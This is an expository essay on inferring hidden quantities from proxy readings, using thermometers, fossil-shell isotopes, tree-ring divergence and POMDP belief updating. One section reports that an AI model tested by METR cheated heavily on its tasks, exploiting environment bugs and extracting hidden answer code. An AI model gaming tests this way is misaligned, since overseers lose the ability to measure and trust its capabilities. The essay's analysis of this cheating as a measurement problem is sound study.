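# Inferring Hidden Quantities from Proxy Measurements: Causal Models and Partial Observability

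## Readings, hidden targets and the two kinds of model that link them

Scientists, doctors and engineers often want to know quantities that they cannot measure directly, such as the temperature of an ice-age sea, a patient's risk of dying or a customer's satisfaction. They infer such a quantity, called the target, from a reading, which is whatever an instrument, test, sensor or human evaluator produces. Sometimes they measure another variable, called a proxy, in the target's place, such as the chemistry of a fossil shell for the temperature of the water it grew in. The measurement model is the set of assumptions they use to get from the reading to a claim about the target.

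Two traditions supply models that link a reading to a hidden target. In causal modelling, the analyst specifies which variables cause which, including the target and the reading. In partial-observability models, the analyst treats the target as part of a hidden state and updates a probability distribution over that state as observations come in. The two give exactly the same answer on many problems. They can differ when someone changes the reading directly, which people have a reason to do once who gets paid or what a learning system repeats depends on the reading.

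### The reading and the claim about the room

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes "model-based" accounts of measurement, which start from the distinction between an instrument's reading and a measurement outcome. Philosophers have developed these accounts since the early 2000s by studying how specialists in measurement standards work. A reading is a property of the instrument once the process is over, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire. A measurement outcome is a knowledge claim about the object, usually with a unit and a statement of uncertainty, for example that a thing has a mass of 20±1 grams with a probability of 68%. When the column of a wall thermometer stands at 25, that is a reading, while "the air in this room is at 24 °C, give or take a degree" is an outcome. The two are easy to confuse because people write both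 as numbers, often the same number.

Inferring a room's temperature from a thermometer reading requires several assumptions. The liquid must have had time to reach the temperature of the air, an outside wall must not be cooling the glass, the marks must be in the right places, and the errors must scatter in some known way. Corrections add further assumptions. A measuring rod expands as it warms, for example, so a careful length measurement includes a correction from an equation for thermal expansion, and the constants in that equation had to be measured too. "The temperature of the room" is itself ambiguous, because the air by the window is colder than the air under the ceiling, and a better instrument would not resolve this. Somebody must also have checked the thermometer, but testing a way of measuring a quantity already presupposes some knowledge of that quantity, as Tal (2013) explains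 in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*.

One could skip the step by defining each quantity by the operation that measures it, as Tal says the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927. Length by ruler and length by timed light pulses would then strictly be different quantities, and the temperature of the room would be whatever this thermometer shows. The thermometer could therefore never be wrong, and Tal lists this automatic reliability among the problems that led most later writers to avoid the view. If someone held a match to the bulb, the room would become hot by Bridgman's definition. A defender could amend the definition to rule out matches, but that would bring back assumptions about causes.

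### Observing 25 and forcing 25

Suppose that before anyone looks at the thermometer, the best guess about the room is 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because rooms in this building at this hour usually come out that way. The thermometer's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Both follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve. The column stands at 25. The best estimate is then an average of the prior guess and the reading, in which each counts in proportion to one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so 1/4 for the guess and 1 for the reading:

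(20 × 1/4 + 25 × 1) ÷ (1/4 + 1) = 30 ÷ 1.25 = 24

The reading pulls the estimate four fifths of the way from 20 to 25, and the standard deviation falls from 2 to about 0.89.

In a second version of the scene, somebody holds a match under the bulb until the column reaches 25, and would have stopped at 25 whatever the room's temperature. The reading is the same as before. An observer who knows about the match should leave the estimate at 20 and the standard deviation at 2, because the match warmed the bulb and affected everything else only negligibly.

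In the undisturbed room the observer makes an observation: a variable took a value and the observer noticed. The match is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. To tell the two apart one needs a causal model, a model of which variables produce which and therefore of what would change if somebody set one of them. For the thermometer, two equations are enough. Write T for the temperature of the room, R for the reading, U for whatever makes this room differ from the usual 20, and E for the instrument's error:

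T = 20 + U

R = T + E

In each equation, the quantities on the right cause the one on the left. An intervention that sets R to 25 replaces the second equation with R = 25. The first equation is unchanged, so T keeps its old distribution. Heating the room to 25 with a radiator is an intervention on T. It replaces the first equation and leaves the second unchanged, so the reading can be expected to follow. R = T + E and T = R − E are algebraically equivalent but differ as causal statements, because warming the room moves the thermometer's column, but moving the column does not warm the room. In causal inference notation, P(T | R = 25) is the probability distribution of T after someone observes a reading of 25, and P(T | do(R = 25)) is its distribution after someone forces the reading to 25.

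A formula from information theory quantifies this loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits it to Ludwik Finkelstein, who treated instruments as machines for transmitting information. The information that a reading y conveys about a state x is the logarithm of p(x | y) ÷ p(x), the factor by which the reading raises or lowers the probability of that state. With the figures above, a reading of 25 before the match makes temperatures right around 24 about 16.5 times as probable as they were, which comes to about 4 bits. After the match, the factor is 1 for every temperature, so the reading conveys zero bits. Someone applying the formula gets this answer only if they use the right conditional probability, which requires knowing about the match.

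Interference can also be present from the start, without any tampering. Suppose a defective thermometer in an unheated room responds only to sunlight on its casing. On bright days the air is at 22 degrees and the thermometer reads 25, while on overcast days the air is at 18 and it reads 15. Sunlight here is a confounder, a variable that affects two others and so makes them move together. Someone who kept records for a year could predict the air temperature from the readings without error. But if the owner then brings in a radiator on an overcast day and the air rises to 22, the thermometer still reads 15 and the prediction of 18 is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom defines a test as valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. The thermometer is not valid by this definition, even when its readings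 correlate perfectly with the air temperature, because the air temperature does not cause them.

### Hidden states and beliefs

The other approach begins with a list of the states that the world might be in. The actual state is hidden, and the observer gets only observations that depend on it. An observation function gives the probability of each observation for each state. For the thermometer, a room at T degrees yields readings that spread around T with a standard deviation of 1. The observer maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. In the example, the belief starts as a bell curve around 20 and becomes a narrower one around 24. Bas van Fraassen's account of measurement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also summarises, is similar. Background theory defines a space of possible states for the object, and a measurement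 locates the object in a smaller region of that space.

When the observer is also an agent whose actions change the hidden state, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In a learning system, training usually adjusts the policy to raise a score, called the proxy reward. The true reward is a separate score that expresses what the designer or user wants. If a heating controller's proxy reward depends only on the thermometer reading, the controller gets the same reward for lighting matches near the thermometer as for lighting the boiler, provided both produce the same reading.

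The two approaches require different assumptions from the analyst. A causal modeller assumes the direction of influence: the room's temperature drives the column, and sunlight may drive both. An analyst who works with hidden states assumes a list of states, a starting belief and an observation function, and does not need to ask why the observation function holds. This is usually convenient, but it can mislead the analyst when the match forces the reading to 25, because an observation function worked out for undisturbed thermometers still gives an estimate of 24.

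We can fix this by expanding the hidden state to include whether there is a match at the bulb, as well as the temperature of the room. Suppose the observer gives the match a 1% chance beforehand and assumes that a match could leave the column anywhere between 20 and 60 with equal probability. A reading of 25 then gives an estimate of about 23.9, almost the same as before, but a reading of 30 gives about 20.2. The higher reading produces the lower estimate because a real 30 would be so unlikely in this room that the match becomes the better explanation (about 97% probable). So a hidden-state model can handle interference if the modeller includes it among the states, but knowing to include it takes causal knowledge, even if the modeller doesn't call it that.

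### What more readings would settle

Whether more readings improve an uncertain estimate depends on whether the quantity is identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value uniquely, given the stated assumptions.

The thermometer's error had a standard deviation of 1, and so far its source has not mattered. Suppose the error is fresh noise at each reading, perhaps from small draughts. After a hundred readings that average 25, the estimate is 24.99 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and further readings shrink the standard deviation toward zero. The temperature is identifiable. Suppose instead that the error is a fixed offset, because the factory printed the scale a little too high or too low. If every reading is 25, the estimate is still 24 and the standard deviation still 0.89 after a hundred readings or a million. The readings determine the sum of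 temperature and offset, but not how to divide it. A room at 25 with a perfect thermometer and a room at 23 with a scale that reads two degrees too high produce the same readings. The observer can still calculate an estimate, but the division depends entirely on the prior guesses, however many readings there are.

Only information from outside the series can change that, such as an assumption that the offset is zero or a comparison with melting ice. The sunlit thermometer has a causal version of the same problem. If air temperature and sunlight always rise and fall together, a year of records from the unheated room cannot show whether the column responds to the air or to the sun. Running a radiator for one afternoon can settle the question, because it warms the air without changing the sunlight.

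With the two versions of the error, the same hundred readings of 25 support different outcomes. The hidden value is almost certainly 24.99 under one model of the instrument, and 24, give or take 0.89, under the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, model-based accounts hold in general that the same readings from the same process can yield different outcomes, depending on which outside influences the modeller includes and how they treat the noise.

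### Three time horizons for one AI model

A recent case from AI testing shows how far apart such outcomes can be. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, expresses their ability as a "time horizon", the length of task a model should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The readings are successes and failures on a suite of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff run a model six times on each task, fit a curve for the probability of success against the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

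In June 2026 METR tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating.

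| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The upper end of the widest interval is more than five years of such work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

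If the target is the ability to do the tasks as set, a successful exploit is like the match held to the thermometer's bulb, because it raises the score without using that ability. Each row of the table needs its own assumption about what would have happened without the exploit. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. This may be too harsh, since a model can take a short cut on a task it could have done. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have done the task honestly, or else changes the target to "getting the task marked as done". Discarding the run seems cautious, and the observer was right to discard the thermometer reading, but that left only the prior guess, with all its uncertainty. Similarly, discarding runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

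To find the matches, METR's staff flag suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. Any exploit that goes undetected is still recorded as a success under all three treatments.

The measurement model has other weak points besides cheating. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out two of the three estimates regardless of how exploits are treated. The standard fit also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops that assumption, refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and finds that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and is close to the straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes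 to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

METR still had to make a judgment about risk in June. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using other evidence is reasonable when a measurement can't be trusted, but it means the conclusion depends little on the 228 tasks. Some of that evidence came from the company under evaluation, which also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its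 conclusions.

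## Temperature from thermometers, shells and tree rings

Checking a thermometer against the true temperature requires knowing the true temperature, which people measure with thermometers. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the problem of nomic measurement, after the Greek word for law. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, breaks the problem into steps. People infer a target X from a reading Y using a law X = f(Y). Testing that law requires values of both X and Y, but nobody can observe X.

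An instrument maker can mark 0 where the liquid stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in boiling water, then divide the space between into equal parts. Readings between these fixed points are accurate only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms. Chang compares three thermometers made this way. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26, so at most one of them can be right.

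### Regnault's test

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers in water mixtures whose temperatures he had calculated in advance. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should mix to a temperature exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. In that mixture a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. To settle the question, they would have needed a thermometer they already trusted.

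In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made more progress by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, rather than trying to show that any of them was right. If a type gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree in the same conditions, and Regnault called a type that meets this requirement "comparable". His test needs no theory of heat. It assumes only that a real property has a single value in a given situation, a principle that Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify.

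Mercury thermometers failed the test because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers passed. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. He announced that he would use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

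Regnault used mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in his air thermometer's thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the tubes held so little air that a small error in its temperature hardly affected the result, and because mercury and air thermometers agree closely at the modest temperatures found there. Regnault was also testing whether the final readings agreed, which he could do however he had arrived at them.

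Chang calls this way of working epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The earliest standard was the skin. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water. People first trusted thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and they now trust a thermometer over their hands. The process has no guaranteed end. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Regnault could always have varied one more condition, and at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

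### What agreement between instruments can show

A type of thermometer can pass Regnault's test and still be wrong. Suppose that air expands faster at high temperatures than at low ones, in the same way in every tube. All air thermometers would then agree and share the same error. According to NYU, Regnault never established that air expands in proportion to temperature. He could tell from his readings that one furnace was hotter than another, but not that a rise from 200 to 210 degrees was the same size as a rise from 300 to 310.

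Regnault compared his air thermometer with one containing a gas that Chang's table lists as sulfuric acid, and near 320 °C the two differed by almost 3 degrees. If thermometers of the same type had agreed with one another in both cases, comparability alone could not have decided between the two types. Two of the defective thermometers that respond only to sunlight would also agree at every hour of the day, without measuring the air's temperature.

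Philosophers disagree about what it proves when many instruments agree. Realists argue that instruments made from different materials would be unlikely to agree unless some real quantity were driving them all. Coherentists reply that scientists keep the instruments that agree and discard or adjust the rest, so scientists produce some of the agreement themselves. The history of measuring furnace temperatures gives coherentists some support. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics rejected his figures as too high. Chang finds that each of the critics' own methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that the main strength of these methods was that they agreed with each other.

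The realist has the stronger argument when the methods are unlikely to share an error. Two air thermometers filled to different densities both rely on air, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an air thermometer and, say, one that uses the electrical resistance of a wire. Even then, agreement is evidence that the readings have a common cause, but it doesn't show what that cause is.

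Scientists who study past climates have an advantage over Regnault because they already have thermometers. Watkins (2024), in *Paleoclimate Proxies and the Benefits of Disunity*, compares their work to what Chang calls metrological extension, which means extending a way of measuring beyond the conditions in which it was developed. Researchers can compare a natural record with thermometer readings where both exist, then apply the relation to times before thermometers, but other things may have changed between the two periods.

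### Oxygen isotopes in fossil shells

Foraminifera are single-celled sea organisms, many of which build shells of calcite using oxygen from the surrounding water. Most oxygen atoms have a mass of 16, and a few have a mass of 18. The two vibrate with different energies in a crystal, and as a result calcite takes up slightly more of the heavy kind when the water is cold. Chemists express the proportion as δ¹⁸O (here just δ), the difference between a sample's ratio of heavy to light oxygen and that of a standard, in parts per thousand (per mil):

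δ = (ratio in sample ÷ ratio in standard − 1) × 1000

The chemist Harold Urey worked out the size of the effect from theory. Boudinot and Wilson (2020), in *Does a proxy measure up?*, give his figure as 4.4 per mil between 0 and 25 °C, which comes to one per mil for every 5.7 degrees. Samuel Epstein then led the work of calibrating the method. The philosopher Joe Wilson, the second of that pair, gives the group's equation of 1951:

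T = 14.8 − 5.41δ

For example, a core of sea-floor mud might contain one shell from a warm period with δ = −2.0 and another from an ice age with δ = −0.9. The equation gives 25.6 °C for the warm period and 19.7 °C for the ice age, a difference of about 6 degrees. In 1953 Epstein and colleagues revised the equation to a slight curve, T = 16.5 − 4.3δ + 0.14δ², which gives 25.7 °C and 20.5 °C for the same shells, a difference of about 5.2 degrees. The straight line is easier to work with and close enough for the argument that follows.

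Cesare Emiliani, a research associate in Urey's laboratory, applied the method to cores from around the world. He concluded in 1955 that equatorial seas had warmed and cooled by as much as 6 °C over the glacial cycles.

The method's weakness was that a shell takes its oxygen from the sea, so a sea with more heavy oxygen produces shells with more heavy oxygen at any given temperature. Water with light oxygen evaporates more readily, and as the vapour travels towards the poles, the water with heavy oxygen rains out first. The snow that builds an ice sheet is therefore unusually low in heavy oxygen, and the sea left behind has a higher proportion of it. When the ice melts, the light oxygen returns to the sea. In 1967 the British geologist Nicholas Shackleton argued that much of what Emiliani had interpreted as warming was the effect of this meltwater.

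To include the water, write w for how much heavier the sea was than it is today, in per mil:

T = 14.8 − 5.41(δ − w)

The laboratory measures δ, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, T and w. If the ice-age sea had the same composition as today's (w = 0), the ice-age shell in the example grew in water 6 degrees colder than the warm-period one. If w was 0.5, the water was 3.2 degrees colder. If w was 1.1, the temperature did not change, and the whole difference in δ came from ice. Measuring a thousand more shells from the same layer would not separate T from w, for the same reason that a million readings from a misprinted thermometer cannot reveal its fixed offset.

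Species that live on the deep-sea floor provide a check. The water there is already within a few degrees of freezing, so it cannot have been 6 degrees colder in an ice age. If their shells show as large a shift as the shells of surface species, much of the shift must come from a change in the water's composition rather than its temperature.

None of this would have surprised Urey, who wanted people to use the method only where they knew or could determine the composition of the ancient water. Emiliani probably knew about the effect of ice too. Wilson describes ice volume as missing from the original model, but Boudinot and Wilson cite Emiliani's 1955 paper as showing that ice had changed the composition of the sea. If so, his dispute with Shackleton was over the size of the effect.

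A second proxy can supply the missing equation. Foraminifera take up more magnesium relative to calcium in warmer water, and in the 1990s researchers developed this ratio, Mg/Ca, into a thermometer. Suppose Mg/Ca in the two example shells indicates a cooling of 3 degrees. Then 3 = 5.41 × (1.1 − w), so w is about 0.55, and ice accounts for about half of the isotope signal. An error of one degree in the Mg/Ca temperature changes the estimate of w by 0.18.

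Besides temperature, Mg/Ca depends on how much magnesium the seawater contained, on salinity and acidity, and on whether the shell partly dissolved on the sea floor, which removes magnesium-rich calcite first. Two proxies are most useful together when their errors have different causes. Acidity is therefore a particular problem, because it also affects the oxygen isotopes, and a change in it would bias both proxies at once.

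### Correcting for what nobody can control

A mercury thermometer, like a shell, shows temperature only through one of its effects, the expansion of a liquid. Boudinot and Wilson therefore reject scientists' common description of thermometer readings as direct and shell readings as indirect. They argue that the two differ in how people deal with other causes of the reading, which they call confounding causal factors. Air pressure would also affect the mercury, so the maker seals it in glass. Researchers cannot seal off an ice-age ocean, so they have to estimate how far the ice shifted the isotopes and subtract that from the signal. Wilson calls this vicarious control, and on his account a measurement is a proxy measurement to the degree that it depends on such corrections.

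In causal terms, the glass is an intervention, since it stops the pressure of the room from reaching the mercury. Vicarious control leaves the disturbing cause in place and removes its effect by calculation, so it can be only as good as the estimate of that cause. Boudinot and Wilson rank proxies by the quality of that estimate, and the best case is a separate measurement of the water's composition. For shells 100 million years old, that measurement is often unavailable, so some researchers assume an average value for an ocean without ice sheets and adjust it for latitude using the pattern in today's seas. Boudinot and Wilson point out that the error in such an assumption is hard to quantify.

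Proxies for which researchers have only a correlation rank lowest. In 2002 a group found that the structure of certain fats in modern sea-floor mud varied with the temperature of the sea surface above, and used this relationship to estimate past temperatures, a method called TEX86. The microbes that make most of these fats turned out to live well below the surface. Laboratory cultures then showed that the structure also depends on oxygen and nutrients, which often vary with temperature today but may not have done so in the past. Researchers still publish TEX86 temperatures, but Boudinot and Wilson argue that the uncertainty is much larger than many report.

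The line between physical and vicarious control is blurry even for thermometers. Regnault's correction for the air in his thin tubes was vicarious control inside the best thermometer of its time. Wilson accepts that the difference is a matter of degree, and adds that proxies are not less reliable in principle, because reliability depends on how well researchers have dealt with the confounders. That seems right for known confounders, but physical control has an edge against unknown ones. A sealed tube keeps out anything that cannot pass through glass, whether or not its maker thought of it, while researchers can subtract only the effects of causes they have identified.

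Researchers can respond to unknown errors by comparing proxies that are unlikely to share them. Watkins gives this as one reason to leave proxies unstandardised. Researchers mostly calibrate each proxy against thermometers rather than other proxies. If they adjusted tree rings to fit sediments, the two would agree whether or not either was right, and any error in the sediment record would pass into the tree-ring record. When the records are kept separate, agreement between them is still evidence that they are right. Watkins found one exception, a proposal to calibrate fossil plants and mammals against each other in a study of rainfall in Europe about 20 million years ago. There were few alternatives because some of the mammals have no close living relatives to compare with modern records.

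Combining Mg/Ca with oxygen isotopes gives up this independence. Before combining them, a researcher has two temperatures and can check whether they match. Once the researcher has used the Mg/Ca temperature in the isotope equation to find w, the isotopes will match it automatically. With two equations for two unknowns, there is no spare measurement for a test like Regnault's.

Watkins extends her argument to the way researchers store data. In a public database run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, researchers stated which calibration they used for only 6 of 17 datasets of bottom-water conditions inferred from Mg/Ca and 8 of 23 datasets of surface temperature inferred from strontium in corals. She suggests that leaving out the calibration has the benefit of discouraging people from merging records whose errors nobody understands. This is less convincing than her point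 about independence, because a missing calibration also prevents anyone from finding an error or recalculating old temperatures with a better equation. Watkins does not claim that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Trees that stopped tracking the warming

Near the cold limit of forests, conifers tend to grow denser wood at the end of a warm summer. Researchers X-ray thin slices of wood and record the maximum density in each annual ring. The biology linking warmth to density is still debated, so they have no theoretical slope like Urey's. Instead, they fit a statistical relation between ring density and thermometer records over the decades that have both, then apply it to older rings. This works only if the trees responded to temperature in the same way throughout the whole period.

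Many trees at high northern latitudes stopped tracking temperature reliably during the period of thermometer records. In *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree growth to temperature at high northern latitudes*, Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues (1998) studied wood density at hundreds of sites. Averaged over large regions, density closely followed summer temperature from year to year, but from about the 1960s its long-term trend fell behind the warming. In some regions the shortfall reached two standard deviations. Researchers call this the divergence problem.

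*On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests* (D'Arrigo, Rob Wilson and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the evidence. Between 1970 and 1992, land thermometers north of the tropics showed 0.28 °C of warming per decade. Hemispheric tree-ring reconstructions showed at most about 0.20 °C, and one version showed hardly any. In Alaska, the correlation between year-to-year changes in ring growth and in early-summer temperature fell from 0.62 before 1970 to 0.31 afterwards. But at some sites, including a well-known stand of Siberian pines in Mongolia, growth kept pace with the warming.

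Nobody was trying to change these readings, as somebody was with the match under the thermometer. The relation changed anyway, and researchers have proposed several reasons:

- Warmer summers may have dried the soil, so that water began to limit growth in place of cold. In Alaska, growth began to correlate with rainfall as its link to temperature weakened.
- Trees may have an optimum temperature, above which more warmth harms them. At one site in the Yukon the best July average was 12.4 °C, and summers since the 1960s have consistently exceeded the optimum.
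- More winter snow may have delayed the start of the growing season in Siberia.
- Air pollution may have reduced the sunlight that reaches the trees, an effect known as global dimming.
- The fault may lie partly with the thermometers or the statistics. The Yukon site looks much less anomalous with a different correction of the nearby weather station's record.

D'Arrigo and colleagues could not choose between these causes because many of them changed together over the twentieth century, as sunlight and air temperature did for the sunlit thermometer. Heating the air with a radiator could separate the two effects on the thermometer, but nobody can warm a whole forest for thirty years while holding its rainfall and sunlight fixed.

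The latest large study, *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree‐Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains* (Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of the divergence to method. The team sampled at least 50 living trees at each of nine sites between Utah and the Arctic. When they followed the 1998 procedure, the temperatures estimated from the trees were more than 1 °C below the thermometer readings by 2020. They then changed the procedure one step at a time. Wood density drifts as a tree ages, so researchers fit a curve to each tree's record and remove it, but a poorly chosen curve can remove some of the warming as well. The team replaced the curve used in 1998, and also replaced the fixed April–September season with the months that mattered most at each site. The table gives the shortfall in the trees' warming trend over 1951–2020, measured against daily maximum temperatures.

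| Method | Northern sites | Southern sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 curve, April–September | 1.49 °C | 1.14 °C |
| New curve, April–September | 0.90 °C | 0.38 °C |
| New curve, best months for each site | 0.33 °C | 0.12 °C |

When Kunz and colleagues merged the northern sites and compared them with regional temperatures, the shortfall was only 0.09 °C. Trying many methods can produce one that fits the thermometers by chance. Kunz and colleagues guarded against this when choosing the months by using only year-to-year changes, which contain no long-term trend, and the trend still improved. They had no such safeguard for the choice of curve, although other studies in the region had already used the same one. *Exploring potential drivers of divergence in tree-ring based temperature reconstructions* (2025) also found that, in the Yukon, the choice of curve and the use of daily maximum temperatures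 made a large difference.

Some of the change comes from the trees themselves, regardless of the method used. In the north, the link with spring and early-summer temperatures has weakened since the 1960s, while the link with July and August temperatures has held. In the south, the merged record lost its significant correlation with temperature in the 1980s and 1990s, and the gap between tree-based and measured temperatures increasingly follows drought. The southern trend now fits the temperature trend well, but any two rising series will match in trend whether or not one causes the other. The samples came from MONOSTAR, a European project that has visited 69 sites in 17 countries and is building a model of how the rings form. According to its progress report for the period to September 2025, CORDIS's *Modelling non-stationary tree growth responses to global warming*, a conclusive explanation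 is still missing.

### What the divergence does to older temperatures

Divergence also distorts temperature estimates for centuries before thermometers. Suppose researchers calibrate on a hundred years of data. In the first fifty years, an average ring corresponds to a temperature of 0 on some scale. In the last fifty, the air is one degree warmer but the rings look the same. A fit to the whole century assigns the average ring a temperature of 0.5, so the estimate for every medieval year with an average ring is half a degree too warm. This makes recent warming look smaller by comparison than it was.

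Many researchers avoid this bias by leaving the recent decades out of the calibration, but that also removes the warmest years on record, which are the best test of how trees respond to warmth. The problem is worse if trees have an optimum temperature. If growth peaks at 12.4 °C and falls off symmetrically on either side, Julys at 11.4 °C and 13.4 °C produce the same ring, and a warm medieval summer could be mistaken for a cool one.

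Whether divergence affects estimates of past temperatures depends on whether it also happened in earlier centuries. D'Arrigo and colleagues describe a 2004 test by Cook and colleagues, similar to Regnault's, that compared eight long tree-ring records from the far north, where divergence is common, with six from further south. The two groups separated after about 1950 but tracked each other reasonably well in earlier centuries, back to the medieval warm period. This suggests that the divergence is new and probably caused by human activity, which would leave most of the older record usable. But the comparison is least reliable for the medieval warm period, when earlier trees are most likely to have passed an optimum, because few samples survive from it.

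## A hidden state tracked through noisy observations

Shells and tree rings record conditions that are long past and that no researcher can affect. In other problems, the hidden quantity keeps changing, new readings keep arriving, and somebody has to act before the answer is certain. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the example of a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots when it turns, and its sensors can register a corridor as a corner. It has to estimate where it is and decide where to go next.

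### The parts of the model

Kaelbling and colleagues took the POMDP from operations research. It has six parts:

- a set of states, one of which is the actual state of the world at each step
- a set of actions
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
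- a set of observations
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Measurements are ordinary actions in this model. Reading a sign and rolling down a corridor can each change the world, provide information, or do both.

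The transition function is causal because it gives the results of the agent's actions. Schulte and Poupart (2024) draw the whole POMDP as a causal graph in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue that every standard reinforcement-learning setting implicitly contains a causal model.

### Updating the belief

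The agent's belief b gives each state s a probability b(s). Suppose the agent takes action a and then observes o. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a state s′:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × P(s′ | a, b) ÷ P(o | a, b)

The first factor is the observation function. The second is the probability of arriving in s′, which the agent gets by adding up all the ways of arriving there. The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Written out, the update is:

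b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. At first the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary squares. After it moves east, the probabilities of the four squares, based on the transition function alone, are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. But the agent does not see the goal, which rules out the third square. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probability of the last square rises to 0.736, so the agent has a fairly good idea of where it is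 even though both observations were the same.

### Why the belief is enough

After an hour of this, the agent has a long history of actions and observations, but it can discard the history and keep only the belief. Given the current state, what happens next doesn't depend on earlier events. So for any plan, the probability of a future observation is the sum over states of b(s) times the probability of that observation starting from s. The history affects this sum only through b(s). Two agents with different histories but the same belief therefore have the same prospects under every plan, and the same plan is best for both.

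An agent needs to know how probable its most likely state is, because that affects what it should do next. If it is 60% sure of its location, it should perhaps stop and look for a landmark, but if it is 97% sure, it should keep going.

Since the belief is enough, the agent can treat it as a fully visible state. The reward for an action is then the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by b(s). Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this average is the true expected reward if the transition and observation functions are correct, because the belief then gives the true probabilities of the states. They admit that the formula looks strange, since the agent seems to earn a reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Finding the best policy is a separate and much harder problem, and their exact algorithm became impractical at around 15 states.

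### The tiger problem

In their best-known example, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100, and opening the other brings a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1. It then hears a growl from the left or the right, which matches the tiger's side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game starts again.

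Listening does not move the tiger, so the transition step leaves the belief unchanged and only the observation updates it. Each growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl from the right divides them by the same amount. A left growl and a right growl cancel, so the belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other.

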